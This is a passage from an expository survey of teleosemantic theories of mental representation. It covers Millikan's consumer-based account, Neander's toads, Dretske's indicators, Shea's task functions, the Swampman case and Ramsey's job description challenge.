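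A related objection is harder to answer this way. A fly would not have helped the frog if it was infected or if a crow was standing next to it. Karen Neander argued in 1995 that by Millikan's rule the signal should therefore mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the visual system would then need the function of making signals that matched this condition. To have that function, the system would have to be sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and the frog's eye is not. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes the content depend partly on what the producer can detect. Millikan rejects many readers' interpretation of her early theory, that the consumer alone fixes content. In her more recent work she gives producers a larger role, arguing that representations made in the Normal way always carry information about what they represent.

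Other critics say that the signal could equally mean "small dark speck", since most specks that move in this way near a frog are flies. Millikan later answered that specks explain the frog's success only statistically. A speck makes it likely that the frog will get a fly, but only the fly nourishes the frog. On Neander's theory, the content is determined by what the eye responds to, so the signal means "something small, dark and moving".

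Paul Pietroski argued the point in 1992 with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning, where they can see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu that have it away from the snorf. By Millikan's rule, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way and does not represent red. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu will eagerly join them. Some of the kimu may never have seen a snorf and could not recognise one.

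Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state can represent something other than its cause. Otherwise no tortoise could think that there is food over there, because a tortoise cannot see whether something is nutritious. This is true, but the tortoise will find out whether it was right by eating, while the kimu never learn anything about snorf. Biologists who study animal behaviour have a similar concern. Withrington objects that contents based on benefit do not match what animals can perceive, and that they differ from the contents ethologists assign, on independent grounds, to explain what animals do. The two sides may be explaining different things. The kimu go to the flag because they see red, but kimu with this brain state exist because there are no snorf on hilltops.

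### Representations that describe and direct at once

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. A function of the call is to bring the chicks to the food, so it is directive and means roughly "come here and eat". The call also succeeds only if there is food, so it is descriptive too and means "here's food". Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end.

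Millikan thinks it more likely that the hen's food call leads the chick directly to run to her than that the chick forms the belief that there is food by the hen, recalls its desire to eat, infers that it should go to the hen, and then goes. The chick goes where the hen finds food, so when the place of the food changes, the chick's path changes to match, without any inference. The call is also not a description and a command joined together, because the chick would then still need some means of combining the two.

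This bears on Guthrie's complaint that Tolman had left his rat buried in thought. In "Biosemantics", as Polo Camacho and Symons quote her, Millikan agrees that human beliefs are "impotent" without suitable desires, and desires without suitable beliefs. In her view, though, separate beliefs evolved later than the call that combines both roles. An animal can use representations of pure facts and pure goals only if it can combine them, which requires at least simple practical inference. Early animals that had only pushmi-pullyu representations faced no gap between knowing and acting. Tolman's rats probably did, since they took a path that no earlier run had connected with food.

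Millikan also applies the idea to people. An intention to go to the dentist on Tuesday directs a person to go, but it also describes her future, so she can plan the rest of the week around it. Storing the same thing twice, once as a goal and once as a prediction, would waste space. Even the bee may be more complicated than its dance suggests. Millikan cites evidence that the dance leads a bee to mark the nectar on an inner map, and that a bee ignores a dance for a place where it has previously found a large body of water. But if all the bee ever does with the mark is fly to it, in her view the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation.

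Artiga argues that this idea covers too many representations. On the standard theory, every representation has a consumer whose function is to produce some effect. If a representation commands whatever effect its consumer is supposed to produce, then every descriptive representation is also a command, and the pushmi-pullyu idea no longer distinguishes the simple signals that Millikan had in mind. A defender could reply that the umbrella belief commands no particular effect, because it can lead its owner to go to the closet, stay at home or draw a conclusion about Susan, depending on what she wants. This reply preserves the distinction between pure descriptions and pushmi-pullyu representations for flexible animals, but makes it depend on how many things the consumer can do with the representation.

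### How signals can acquire a meaning

David Lewis described a simple kind of signalling game in the 1960s to show how there could be conventions that nobody had ever agreed on. Brian Skyrms later used such games to study signals among animals and even simpler senders and receivers. Vervet monkeys provide a convenient example. In the chapter *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau quotes the finding that they run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Suppose that there are no alarms yet, only two meaningless noises, A and B. Leopards and eagles are equally common. The caller sees which of them is coming, and the listener hears only the noise. If the listener does the right thing, both monkeys score 1, and otherwise neither scores anything:

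| | Listener climbs | Listener looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Eagle | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let x be the share of callers who are born to make noise A for leopards and B for eagles, while the rest do the reverse. Let y be the share of listeners who are born to climb at A and look up at B, while the rest do the reverse. A caller of the first kind scores 1 whenever it meets a listener of the first kind, so its average score is y. The other callers average 1 − y. If monkeys leave offspring in proportion to their scores, the share of the first kind of caller in the next generation is

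x′ = xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y))

The same reasoning gives the same value for the listeners. If both shares happen to start at 0.6, they rise over four generations to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and then more than 0.998. If both start at 0.4, they fall towards zero just as quickly, and A becomes the noise for eagles. The outcome depends only on whether x + y starts above or below 1.

At first, hearing A raises the probability of a leopard only from 0.5 to 0.6. After four generations, it makes a leopard almost certain. Skyrms measures the information in a signal as the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. By this measure, A has gone from carrying about 0.26 bits of information about leopards to carrying almost 1. Millikan's rule now gives A a content, because listeners have come to climb when they hear it as a result of having escaped leopards by doing so. No monkey had to understand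 the noise, and nobody had to interpret it from outside. As with the adder, the history of its use settles what A means, since the same vehicle could equally have come to mean "eagle".

In this game, A correlates equally with leopards and with climbing, so it is a pushmi-pullyu signal. To separate "leopard" from "climb", we would need listeners that respond differently to the same signal, for example because some are already in a tree.

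The game also has limits. If nine attacks in ten come from leopards, a listener that always climbs scores 0.9 without listening. When every listener does this, callers gain nothing by making different noises for different predators, and when no caller does so, listeners gain nothing by paying attention. The population can therefore get stuck without a signal. The result also depends on callers and listeners wanting the same outcome. Finally, the model explains how the noise gets its meaning, but it assumes, without explaining, that monkeys can tell a leopard from an eagle and can climb a tree.

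### Is the consumer another little man?

On Millikan's account, the consumer comes between the representation and the action, as the homunculus did, but it doesn't have to know what the representation means. The frog's prey-catching mechanism has no concept of food. It sends the tongue to a certain place, and the signal is about food because earlier frogs got food by doing the same. Millikan can therefore reject the premise that a state's content can guide a system only if some part of the system understands it. Artiga notes that even "interpreter", a word some of these theories use, can be defined in purely causal terms, as a system that takes the representation as input and has the function of producing some activity as output.

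Some consumers still do difficult things, such as using the rat's stored location to work out a new path. Saying that selection favoured a consumer's ancestors does not explain how it does this. That is a task for Dennett's method. The two views are compatible because Millikan tries to explain only why a state has the content it has.

### How little may a consumer do?

The notion of a consumer would be trivial if it covered everything that a state affects, since the gears of a clock would then count as consumers of its spring. Defining a consumer as whatever treats a state as a representation would be just as empty, because it presupposes what a theory of representation should explain. Millikan's requirements rule out some cases. The biceps moves the bones of the forearm, but its contraction isn't a signal to them, because the bones have no function of doing different things depending on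 what the biceps signals. Rain clouds don't represent anything either, even though many animals take shelter when they see them, because nothing has the function of producing clouds as warnings.

Critics think Millikan's rule still counts too many things as representations. When the blood becomes too concentrated, a brain region called the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. The hormone has a producer and a consumer with matching functions, and the kidneys' response helps only if the blood really is too concentrated. By Millikan's rule, vasopressin therefore represents that the blood is too concentrated. But we can explain everything the kidneys do by saying that concentrated blood causes the release of the hormone, which causes them to save water, and calling the hormone a representation adds nothing to this explanation.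 Similarly, pulling the trigger of a flintlock pistol makes a spark that ignites the powder, but hardly anyone would say the spark represents that someone has pulled the trigger.

Some philosophers therefore require the consumer to be active in some way, but it has proved difficult to say how. One could require it to be able to respond to the same signal in more than one way. But if the body sometimes released a second substance that stopped vasopressin from working, the kidneys would respond differently on different occasions without being any more active. One could instead require the consumer to be able to do the same thing without the signal. But if another organ released another hormone with the same effect, the kidneys would meet this requirement too, and vasopressin would work exactly as it does now.

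A more promising proposal is that the mechanism which registers the signal and the mechanism which generates the behaviour must be separate, with neither part of the other. This requires the right arrangement of parts, but no intelligence. When an ant smells an alarm chemical, it runs towards the source. The mechanism that makes it run also works when it is looking for food, so we can explain how the ant runs without mentioning the alarm. The alarm explains why it runs now and in this direction. The kidney fails the test because the parts that register the hormone belong to the machinery that takes up the water. The bacterium probably also fails, because the turning of its magnets is part of how it swims downwards. The robot with the stored coordinates passes if its motors can also carry out other commands.

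The proposal gives a sufficient condition for representation, not a necessary one, and it is harder to apply inside a brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, can represent how rewarding a possible outcome would be. Other activity then represents how good each available action is. If we count computing these action values as the behaviour, the same mechanism may both register the outcome values and generate the result, in which case the condition is not met. If we count only what the whole body does as behaviour, choosing and moving are separate, and the condition is met. Philosophers would have to decide which division explains more before they could apply the condition to such a case.

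Papineau once responded to such simple cases by doubting whether we should talk of representation outside language and everyday psychology, though he did not want to stop anyone from speaking of chemical messengers. He later proposed an account that covers simpler creatures too. Millikan uses the term liberally, and even counts the height of the arms on a steam engine's governor, the spinning device that controls the supply of steam, as a representation. If she is right, very little is required to be a representation, and most of what interests us about minds must come from what the consumers of their representations can do.

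### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact replica of him while destroying his own body. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and none of his friends notices a difference. In a passage that opens Millikan's *On Swampkinds*, Davidson denied that this Swampman could mean anything by its noises or have any thoughts. He wrote that it can't recognise his friends because it never met them.

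Millikan's theory leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. Swampman's parts are not copies of earlier parts that did something useful, so they have no proper functions, and without proper functions none of its states has any content. Many philosophers find this absurd. Swampman would reach for the umbrella when it rained, and its brain would be in the same state as Davidson's when Davidson reached for his. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) states the objection that representation surely depends on how a cognitive system is now, not on where it came from.

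The usual reply to the Swampman objection is that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is, not of what we are inclined to call representation, just as chemistry tells us what water is even though people can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else. *Millikan's Historical Kinds* traces her view back to the idea of copying. If a thing has its function because it is a copy of earlier things that survived when others did not, then something that isn't a copy has no function. Defenders still can't dismiss Swampman as science fiction because, as Artiga points out, a theory of what representation is must hold necessarily, so it has to apply to imaginary cases too. Millikan's followers have to accept that Swampman's first "beliefs" are about nothing.

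They can make this easier to accept. Davidson's state leads him to the umbrella partly because his brain has a history of adjusting to where things are, whereas Swampman's does so by a coincidence so great that no theory of minds need explain it. Swampman also wouldn't lack content for long. A state can gain a function through learning or, on Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, by having helped a system survive. Once Swampman has found its way to the kitchen a few times and kept the habits that worked, some of its states have the function of helping it find the kitchen. It is still odd that Swampman couldn't notice any change at that point.

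The objection concerns history rather than consumers, so someone could keep the consumer and define a part's function by what it does now. Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay have proposed theories that do not appeal to history, but Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that all such theories run into trouble because they rely on what producers or consumers are disposed to do. One difficulty is that if a part's function is just what it is now disposed to do, the part cannot have a function it is unable to perform. A heart too damaged to pump would no longer have the function of pumping, and a frog whose damaged brain made it snap at its own legs would not be making a mistake.

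## Theories that fix content without a consumer

Someone can accept that content depends on history but doubt that it depends on a consumer. The consumers in Millikan's theory understand nothing, so the regress is no reason to reject them. Some of her rivals reject them because they think an animal's senses can't represent what they can't detect. Others do so because they think the connections in a brain cross and loop too much for anyone to divide it into parts that make representations and parts that use them.

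### Dretske's recruited indicators

Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of information, in which a state indicates a condition only if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition has a probability of one whenever the state occurs. Representations can be false, but nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it.

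Dretske saw from the case of marine bacteria that appealing to functions wasn't enough, because it left open whether their magnets had the function of indicating less oxygen or the direction of the magnetic field. A second detector wouldn't settle the matter. If the bacteria could also use fading light to find their way down, their inner state might have the function of indicating "magnetic pull this way or less light this way". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske answered in 1986 that the creature must be able to learn. If it can keep acquiring new ways to detect the same distant condition, there is no fixed list of nearer conditions that its state could represent instead. But this requirement seems to rule out innate perception, and he later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

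Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates Dretske's later theory with an animal that learns to reach for a peanut. Suppose a light comes on only when there is a peanut on the right, and the light puts the animal in a certain inner state. At first this state does not affect the animal's reaching. Then the animal happens to reach to the right while the light is on, and gets the peanut. After several such rewards, the state reliably makes the animal reach to the right. The state came to cause this movement because it indicated a peanut there, so it now represents that there is a peanut on the right. If someone later turns on the light without putting out a peanut, the representation is false.

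Dretske's theory gives content a specific role in explaining behaviour. Nerve impulses explain why the animal's hand moves now, while the fact that an internal state indicated a peanut explains why the animal's brain connects that state to that movement. Dretske called the second a structuring cause.

The state's effects help fix its content. It indicated the light as well as the peanut, but only the peanut made reaching worthwhile. However, the effects can only select among things the state already indicated. So a beaver's splash can't mean danger on his theory if most splashes are false alarms.

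Dretske thought content could explain behaviour in this way only if the individual had learned the behaviour. When natural selection has connected internal states to movements, he wrote, what the states indicate "is (and was) irrelevant to what movements they produce". Shea thinks this is a mistake, since selection can also connect a state to a movement because of what the state correlates with. He adds that Dretske's account works best when a single state comes to control a movement, whereas in a brain many states combine to produce a movement. The account also needs the correlation to exist before learning starts, but when engineers train an artificial neural network, its inner states may come to correlate with something at the same time as the network comes to use them.

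### Neander and the toads

Karen Neander also explains a state's content by its causes, but she doesn't require a probability of one. She starts from what she calls response functions. If natural selection favoured a visual system because red things caused it to enter a certain state, the system has the function of responding to red in this way, and the state means that something red is present.

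Her main case study is prey-catching in toads, which the biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert investigated from the late 1960s. Ewert moved dark cardboard shapes around a hungry toad in a glass container and counted how often it turned towards them. A thin strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, made the toad turn often. When the same strip stood on end and moved at right angles to its length, it had little or no effect. Small squares also attracted the toad, but it shrank away from large ones. Certain cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, responded to the shapes much as the toad did.

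None of these shapes was edible. By Millikan's rule, the toad's signal means that there is food, so it is false when the toad turns towards the cardboard strip. Neander's rule makes the signal true, because it represents only a certain combination of size, shape and motion. The toad's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. Neander does use food to explain why the response spread, since things with that combination of features were often nutritious, but she treats this as a background fact of evolution, not as part of what the signal represents.

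Errors are still possible on her theory. A frog with damage to the thalamus, another part of the brain involved in vision, will snap at an experimenter's hand. Its brain is then in the state it is supposed to enter in response to something small, so the state misrepresents the hand.

Neander also has to explain why the signal is about an object rather than the light the object reflects into the eye, since both cause the signal. She answers that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. A critic might say that the toad similarly responds to worm-like shapes as a means of responding to food. Neander can reply that the toad doesn't respond to food at all in her sense, because changing a worm's nutritional value without changing its appearance would change nothing in the toad's visual system.

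Neander argues that scientists need the contents her theory assigns. According to standard theories of vision, the brain first represents the surface features of things and only then the properties that matter for survival. By Millikan's rule, a simple animal's vision may represent only the latter. Shea replies that the scientists want to know how a toad keeps track of prey, and that this question presupposes that the toad represents prey. He also asks us to imagine a toad that moves to a place full of small, dark, moving things that aren't food. It will do badly there, and Neander can't explain its failure by saying that it misrepresents what it sees.

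Both points have some force, but neither shows that the cells in the tectum represent food. A toad whose signals are all true can still starve if it always responds to them by snapping. Cases in which the content doesn't cause the state at all are harder for Neander. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Ganson objects that we see how far away things are partly from cues that are only statistically correlated with distance, not caused by it. Tomorrow can't cause a thought about tomorrow either, though Neander offers her theory only for perception.

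### What the kimu represent

Paul Pietroski's kimu are the main counterexample to fixing content by successful use. These imaginary creatures climb towards the red sunrise and so avoid their predators, the snorf, which they may never have seen. Neander can give the answer Pietroski wanted, that the kimu's brain state represents red, because the mutation made them sensitive to red and not to snorf. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu that run towards it are unlucky but right about what they see.

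Carolyn Price defends Millikan's view that the state is about snorf. She argues that we ascribe contents to make sense of behaviour, and that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than a desire to see red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that wanting to see red is reason enough to climb a hill, or that scientists who study perception may not be looking for good reasons. The second reply seems better, because we can ask how a kimu's eyes and brain steer it uphill without asking whether it has any reason to go there.

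Shea agrees with Millikan, but for different reasons. He suspects that people who insist that the kimu represent red are imagining that the kimu have conscious experiences of colour like ours. He thinks that if we imagine only a simple mechanism, nothing prevents its state from representing something that doesn't cause it. Suppose that patches of light on the ground set off a frog's signal, and that prey tends to land on them a moment later. The prey arrives too late to cause the signal, but Shea thinks the signal represents the prey's location, because the prey landing there explains why snapping there has fed frogs.

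He also explains when an animal would represent both kinds of property. Our own visual system represents an object's size, shape and speed before it classes the object as a fly, and it uses those earlier representations for many other purposes. By the same reasoning, if the kimu had a separate early state that responded to red and also used it to find ripe fruit, that state could represent red. But Pietroski's kimu have just one state with one use. An advantage of Neander's theory is that we can say the state represents red without knowing any of this, but the theory can't explain what the kimu get wrong when they run towards the snorf.

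### Why Shea added an input condition

Shea has also objected to fixing content by successful use alone. We often explain someone's success by saying that she believed something true. For example, John got a beer because he rightly believed there was one in the fridge. In *Consumers need information* (2007), Shea developed Peter Godfrey-Smith's worry that Millikan's theory makes such explanations circular. If a belief is true when the conditions for acting on it successfully hold, then "he succeeded because his belief was true" seems to mean only that he succeeded because those conditions held. Artiga recounts in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* that Shea compares this to explaining why a sleeping pill works by citing its dormitive virtue.

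At this stage Shea still kept the producer and the consumer. He added that a state R can represent a condition C only if it carries information about C, in a much weaker sense than Dretske's:

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur)

This must hold for a common natural reason within some region, and it must be part of the evolutionary explanation of why the system exists.

The beavers show what the condition adds. With the same figures as before (1 unit of energy per dive, 100 saved by escaping a predator, one splash in twenty genuine), a beaver that dives at every splash gains an average of 4 units per dive. If a predator is nearby at only one moment in a thousand, a beaver that dives at random moments loses an average of 0.9 units per dive. Beavers benefit from listening because a predator is at least fifty times as likely to be nearby when there is a splash as at a random moment.

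Suppose a predator is near a pond at one moment in twenty, and the beavers there slap their tails at random. A beaver that dives at every splash still gains an average of 4 units per dive, and does better than one that never dives. If we looked only at the consumer, we would have to say that the splash means danger, although any other random noise would have served as well. Shea's condition rules this out. Millikan can too, because these beavers don't have the function of splashing when there is danger.

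In her reply to Shea, Millikan denies that explaining success by true representation requires mentioning natural information. Artiga also thinks the standard theory can answer the charge of circularity, and he doubts that Shea's version does better. A defender of Millikan could point out that her rule picks out a predator, even though it does so by the predator's role in the beavers' success, and that "The dive helped because there was a predator nearby" is an informative explanation. The charge of circularity therefore seems weaker than the point about the pond. We can work out from a signal's success what had to be true for it to help, but not why the signal tended to come when that was true.

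### Task functions and the relations a system exploits

In his 2018 book, Shea goes further and drops the requirement of a consumer. He starts from what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of circumstances.
2. Natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival helps to explain why the system produces it, or else someone designed the system to produce it.

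His toy example, which resembles the robot with the stored coordinates, is a robot that moves back and forth along a line and has four inner states. The first, r, varies with its position. The second, t, changed at random until the robot came across a power source, and recharging there fixed the value of t. The third is the difference between them, δ = t − r, and the fourth sets the speed of the wheels according to δ. If the power source is at 10 and the robot is at 4, δ is 6 and the robot rolls forward until δ reaches 0. If someone puts it down at 16, δ is −6 and it rolls back. Reaching the power source is a task function because the robot gets there from many starting points and doing so has kept it running.

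Each of these states correlates with many things. If a lamp stands at one end of the line, r correlates with the brightness of the light as well as with the robot's position. Shea's rule is that a state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system performs its task. Brightness would explain the robot's arrival only given the further fact that brightness varies with position. So r represents position, t represents where the power source is, and δ represents how far away it is. The rule doesn't settle whether t means "power source" or "place worth reaching", and Shea accepts that nothing settles it in a system this simple.

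The correlation must also hold for a single reason. Suppose a certain shade of green indicates harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, poison in leaves. Someone who learned from bad meat to avoid that colour would also avoid the poisonous leaves, but would be right about them only by luck.

If a fault makes r read 2 too high, the robot stops at 8 and runs out of power. We can explain this failure by saying that r misrepresents the robot's position. The error doesn't affect t, but it spreads to δ, which reads 0 when the power source is still 2 away. Shea takes such patterns of error as a reason to think representations are real parts of a system and not just a convenient way of describing it.

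A system can also exploit relations other than correlation. In a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, each place cell fires when the rat is at a particular spot. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring spots become linked, so activity in one tends to trigger activity in the next. Shea argues that the rat uses these links to work out short routes to food, even before it sets off. On this account, a link between two cells represents that the two corresponding places are near each other.

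He calls this an exploitable structural correspondence, since the relations among the cells match the relations among the places. Such matches are easy to find, so he sets two conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the inner states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's task. For example, eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. We could define a relation among the vervets' alarm calls for these three predators that matches this order, but no monkey responds to it, so the calls don't represent height.

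### Does Shea's theory need a consumer?

Commentators disagree about whether Shea's theory relies on consumers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it doesn't use the model of producers and consumers. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, write of his "emphasis on the downstream consumers of representations" and conclude that anyone who wants to know what a large language model represents must find out how its parts use one another's output. Shea requires that representations be used somewhere in the processing, but not that any part have the special job of using them. Landau and Keren's practical advice therefore stands, although "consumers" is the wrong word for what he requires.

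In a section on representation without a homunculus, Shea agrees with Dennett and Millikan that no part of a system has to understand its representations, and he extends the point to systems with no consumer. On his account, content arises when a system has a task, its states stand in useful relations to the world, and it processes those states in a way that gets the task done.

The toy robot shows why Shea doesn't want to rely on consumers. The subtraction uses r, but its output is δ, another representation. If we said that the subtraction succeeds when δ is correct, we would be explaining the content of r by the content of δ. Shea avoids this by counting only the success of the whole robot. The place cells raise a similar difficulty. When the rat is planning a route, nothing in it responds to one cell alone, because each cell's activity has an effect only in combination with that of many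 others. Shea doesn't think such cases refute Millikan, but he counts it as an advantage that he can describe them without first dividing the brain into producers and consumers.

Shea doesn't require a consumer, so he needs another way to avoid attributing representations too widely. His first condition on task functions excludes many of the unwanted cases, such as the marine bacteria, which respond to one kind of input in one way, and a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes. But a plant that also closes them when the light changes just meets the condition. Some critics think this shows that his requirements are too weak. Shea can answer that, to have representations, the plant must also have inner states that it processes in the right way, though it is not obvious how much processing is enough.

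### When an old signal gets a new use

The remaining disagreement is clearest when a signal's causes stay the same and its effects change. Suppose the worms in some valley become poisonous to touch, and over many generations the toads there come to flee from them. The cells in the tectum respond to the same moving shapes as before, but now they make the toad run away. On Neander's theory, the cells still represent that combination of size, shape and motion, because the visual system still has the function of responding to it. By Millikan's rule, they now represent danger, because fleeing helped the toads only when there was poison. Shea would agree with Millikan if the shapes correlated with poison, but he wouldn't need to identify a consumer in the toad's brain.

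Neander, Dretske and Shea all grant that a state must have effects. Neander's toads would never have passed on their visual system if its signals had not led them to food, Dretske's inner state has to gain control of the hand, and Shea's states have to contribute to a task. But all three deny that effects alone fix content. Papineau comes closest to the view they reject when he says in *Teleosemantics* that how monkeys behave when they hear an alarm call determines its content. For Dretske, the state must also have indicated what it represents, and for Shea, it must have correlated with what it represents or shared its structure. Only Neander holds that when a state's causes and its successful use would give it different contents, its causes determine which content it has.

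## Ramsey's demand for a job description

Millikan, Dretske and Neander all try to explain what a state such as the toad's prey signal is about. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, objects that philosophers have become so absorbed in this question that they have neglected what a state has to do in a system to be a representation at all. He began to worry about this as a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing connectionist models, which explain mental abilities with networks of simple connected units. When he asked how the units or connections functioned as representations, people often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

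### Two questions about one state

Ramsey's job description challenge is to explain how a state functions as a representation. A theory might assign content to a brain state without showing that the content matters to how the brain works. A cookbook that props a door open has content too, but its recipes play no part in holding the door. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the challenge with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Even if she described all the hormones and filtering units involved, we would still want to know why any of this counts as representing.

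Millikan wrote in 1984 that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to prepare the body for them. Morgan, following Ramsey, doubts that preparing the body is any more representational than filtering the blood. But Millikan does describe a job, mediating between a producer and a consumer, so the complaint, as with vasopressin, is that the job is too easy to do.

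Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, finds two constraints in Ramsey's book that any answer must meet. One is that the states scientists call representations must be recognisably like the things we ordinarily call representations, such as beliefs, memories, maps, books, hand signals and the positions of compass needles, since otherwise there would be no point in using the word. Morgan lists the features that Ramsey treats as central: a representation is about something, it can be wrong, and its content affects what it does. For example, whether I greet a man warmly depends on whether I take him for a friend or an enemy.

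The other constraint is that an answer must be neither too strict nor too lax. If only sentences counted as representations, a rat could not have a map of a maze. But if every state with a reliable cause counted, the claim that minds work with representations would be trivial. Ramsey worries more about answers that are too lax.

The likeness to ordinary representations creates a difficulty, because most maps and books serve as representations only when someone reads them. *Untangling two questions about mental representation* (Ramsey, 2016) again separates a state's role from its content. Ward quotes its statement of the task, which is to show how a brain state can serve as a representation "without something else in the brain functioning as a conscious representation ...". A theorist therefore has to keep whatever makes a map a representation, but without the person who reads it.

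Ramsey examines four notions of representation he finds in cognitive science and thinks two of them meet the job description challenge. He doesn't expect all representations to share a single essence.

### Detectors and know-how

A receptor is a state that reliably responds to some condition in the world. Standard examples are cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and cells in a frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving things. Ramsey denies that responding reliably makes a state a representation. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but we don't say that its job is to represent them. He compares receptors to relay switches, which are triggered by one event and then trigger another. If scientists meant only this kind of state by "representation", their theory would amount to the "remarkably boring thesis" that cognition involves states with specific triggers.

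Morgan compares two taps. One has an infrared sensor that turns on the water when someone holds out her hands, and the other has a handle. We could say that the sensor recognises hands, but it does the same job as the handle, and nobody thinks the handle represents anything.

On Dretske's theory, a representation must respond reliably to something and must have acquired its present effects because of what it responds to. Ramsey thinks these conditions are not enough. Sprevak (2011) reports one of his counterexamples, the firing pin of a gun, in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*. The gun contains the pin because the pin reliably transmits the pull of the trigger to the round, but the pin doesn't represent the pull. In another of Ramsey's examples, someone plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. She relies on the way the shadow depends on the sun's position, but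 only to stay cool. If she also used the shadow to tell the time, it would work as a representation. Ramsey concludes that a system can use a state for its reliable response without using it as a representation.

Tacit representation is supposed to belong to the structure of a system as a whole. Suppose someone trains a small network to turn English verbs into the past tense. Training adjusts the weights, or strengths of the connections between units, until the network gives "walked" for "walk" and "sang" for "sing". No single weight stores the rule "add -ed", because every weight helps to handle many verbs. Many researchers would say that the weights together represent what the network knows. Ramsey replies that this confuses representations with dispositions. The weights dispose the network to produce "walked", just as the structure of a sugar cube disposes it to dissolve in water, but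 the cube doesn't represent dissolving.

Morgan thinks this argument depends on picturing a real representation as something like a printed word, which sits in one place for anyone to see. A computer may scatter the parts of a symbol across its memory, and which symbol they form then depends only on how the processor is disposed to read them. Morgan seems right that a representation can be spread out. But Ramsey could base his case on the fact that a processor can fetch a scattered symbol and use it in one calculation after another, whereas the network never fetches a rule about verbs.

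### Calculations and maps

The two notions Ramsey accepts come from classical computational theories, which explain thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. He finds input-output representation wherever a theorist explains a complex calculation in terms of simpler ones. An example is an electronic adder made of two one-bit adders. If we describe the signals between them only as voltages, we can predict what the whole unit will do, but we can't explain why it is adding. To explain that, we have to treat the signals as standing for digits.

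Morgan objects that Ramsey misunderstands the strategy, which he identifies with Dennett's. Dividing a task is supposed to get rid of the homunculus because the smaller parts no longer handle representations of the things the whole deals with. The adder gives both Ramsey and Morgan some support. Its one-bit adders still handle digits, but the gates inside them do not handle numbers at all, as Morgan's reading requires. The adder also raises a problem for Ramsey, since its signals stand for particular digits only if something outside it, such as the levers and the feeder, determines how to read the voltages.

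Ramsey gives more weight to structural representation, in which a state represents by sharing relational structure with its target, as a map does. Suppose a computer stores a family tree. To find out whether Ann and Bob are cousins, it follows the links up from each of them to see whether they share grandparents. No part of the computer understands what a cousin is, but we can't explain why its answers are right unless the entries stand for people and the links for parenthood. The computer reasons about the family by using the tree, which has the same structure, as a surrogate.

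He contrasts this with receptors by imagining toy cars that have to get through an S-shaped bend without a driver. One has rods that turn the steering wheel away from whatever pushes them inwards. The other has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels to match the bends in the road. In Ramsey's view the rods are only switches, while the groove stands in for the road. We can explain how the rods work without mentioning representation, but to explain why the other car gets round the bend, we have to say that the groove has the shape of the road, even though nothing in the car interprets it.

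The groove's shape alone can't determine which road it represents, because many roads have the same shape. According to Morgan, Ramsey answers that what a structure models depends on what the scientist is trying to explain, so a rat's map represents the maze because the theory is about how the rat gets around the maze. Morgan objects that, on this view, the rat's map had no definite content until someone studied rats. Sprevak thinks Ramsey didn't need a theory of content at all. We may have to suppose that an animal uses an inner model, but the model's content could come from its causes or history rather than its structure. Ramsey moves in this direction in his 2016 paper, where he suggests that some apparently rival theories are complementary, because one explains a state's role and another its content. We could then combine a structural theory of the rat's map with Millikan's or Dretske's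 account of content.

### Back to behaviourism?

Ramsey argues that most connectionist and neuroscientific theories rely on receptors and tacit representation. If so, they do not posit representations, although the scientists who propose them think they do. Morgan compares these scientists to astronomers who kept talking about celestial spheres after Copernicus had made the spheres redundant. Psychologists usually say that inner representations distinguish their theories from behaviourism. But behaviourists such as Clark Hull also posited inner states between stimulus and response. Ramsey thinks these states played much the same role as many of today's "representations", and that much of cognitive science has turned away from representation without anyone noticing.

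Ramsey writes that whether the brain uses representations is an open empirical question. He does not conclude that the newer theories are false or that the classical ones are true, and he thinks many of the theories he criticises may work perfectly well once scientists stop describing them as representational. This change would have consequences outside science, because we ordinarily suppose that people have beliefs, and Ramsey takes beliefs to be inner representations. If the best theories of the mind contain no inner representations, there may be no beliefs, a view that philosophers call eliminative materialism.

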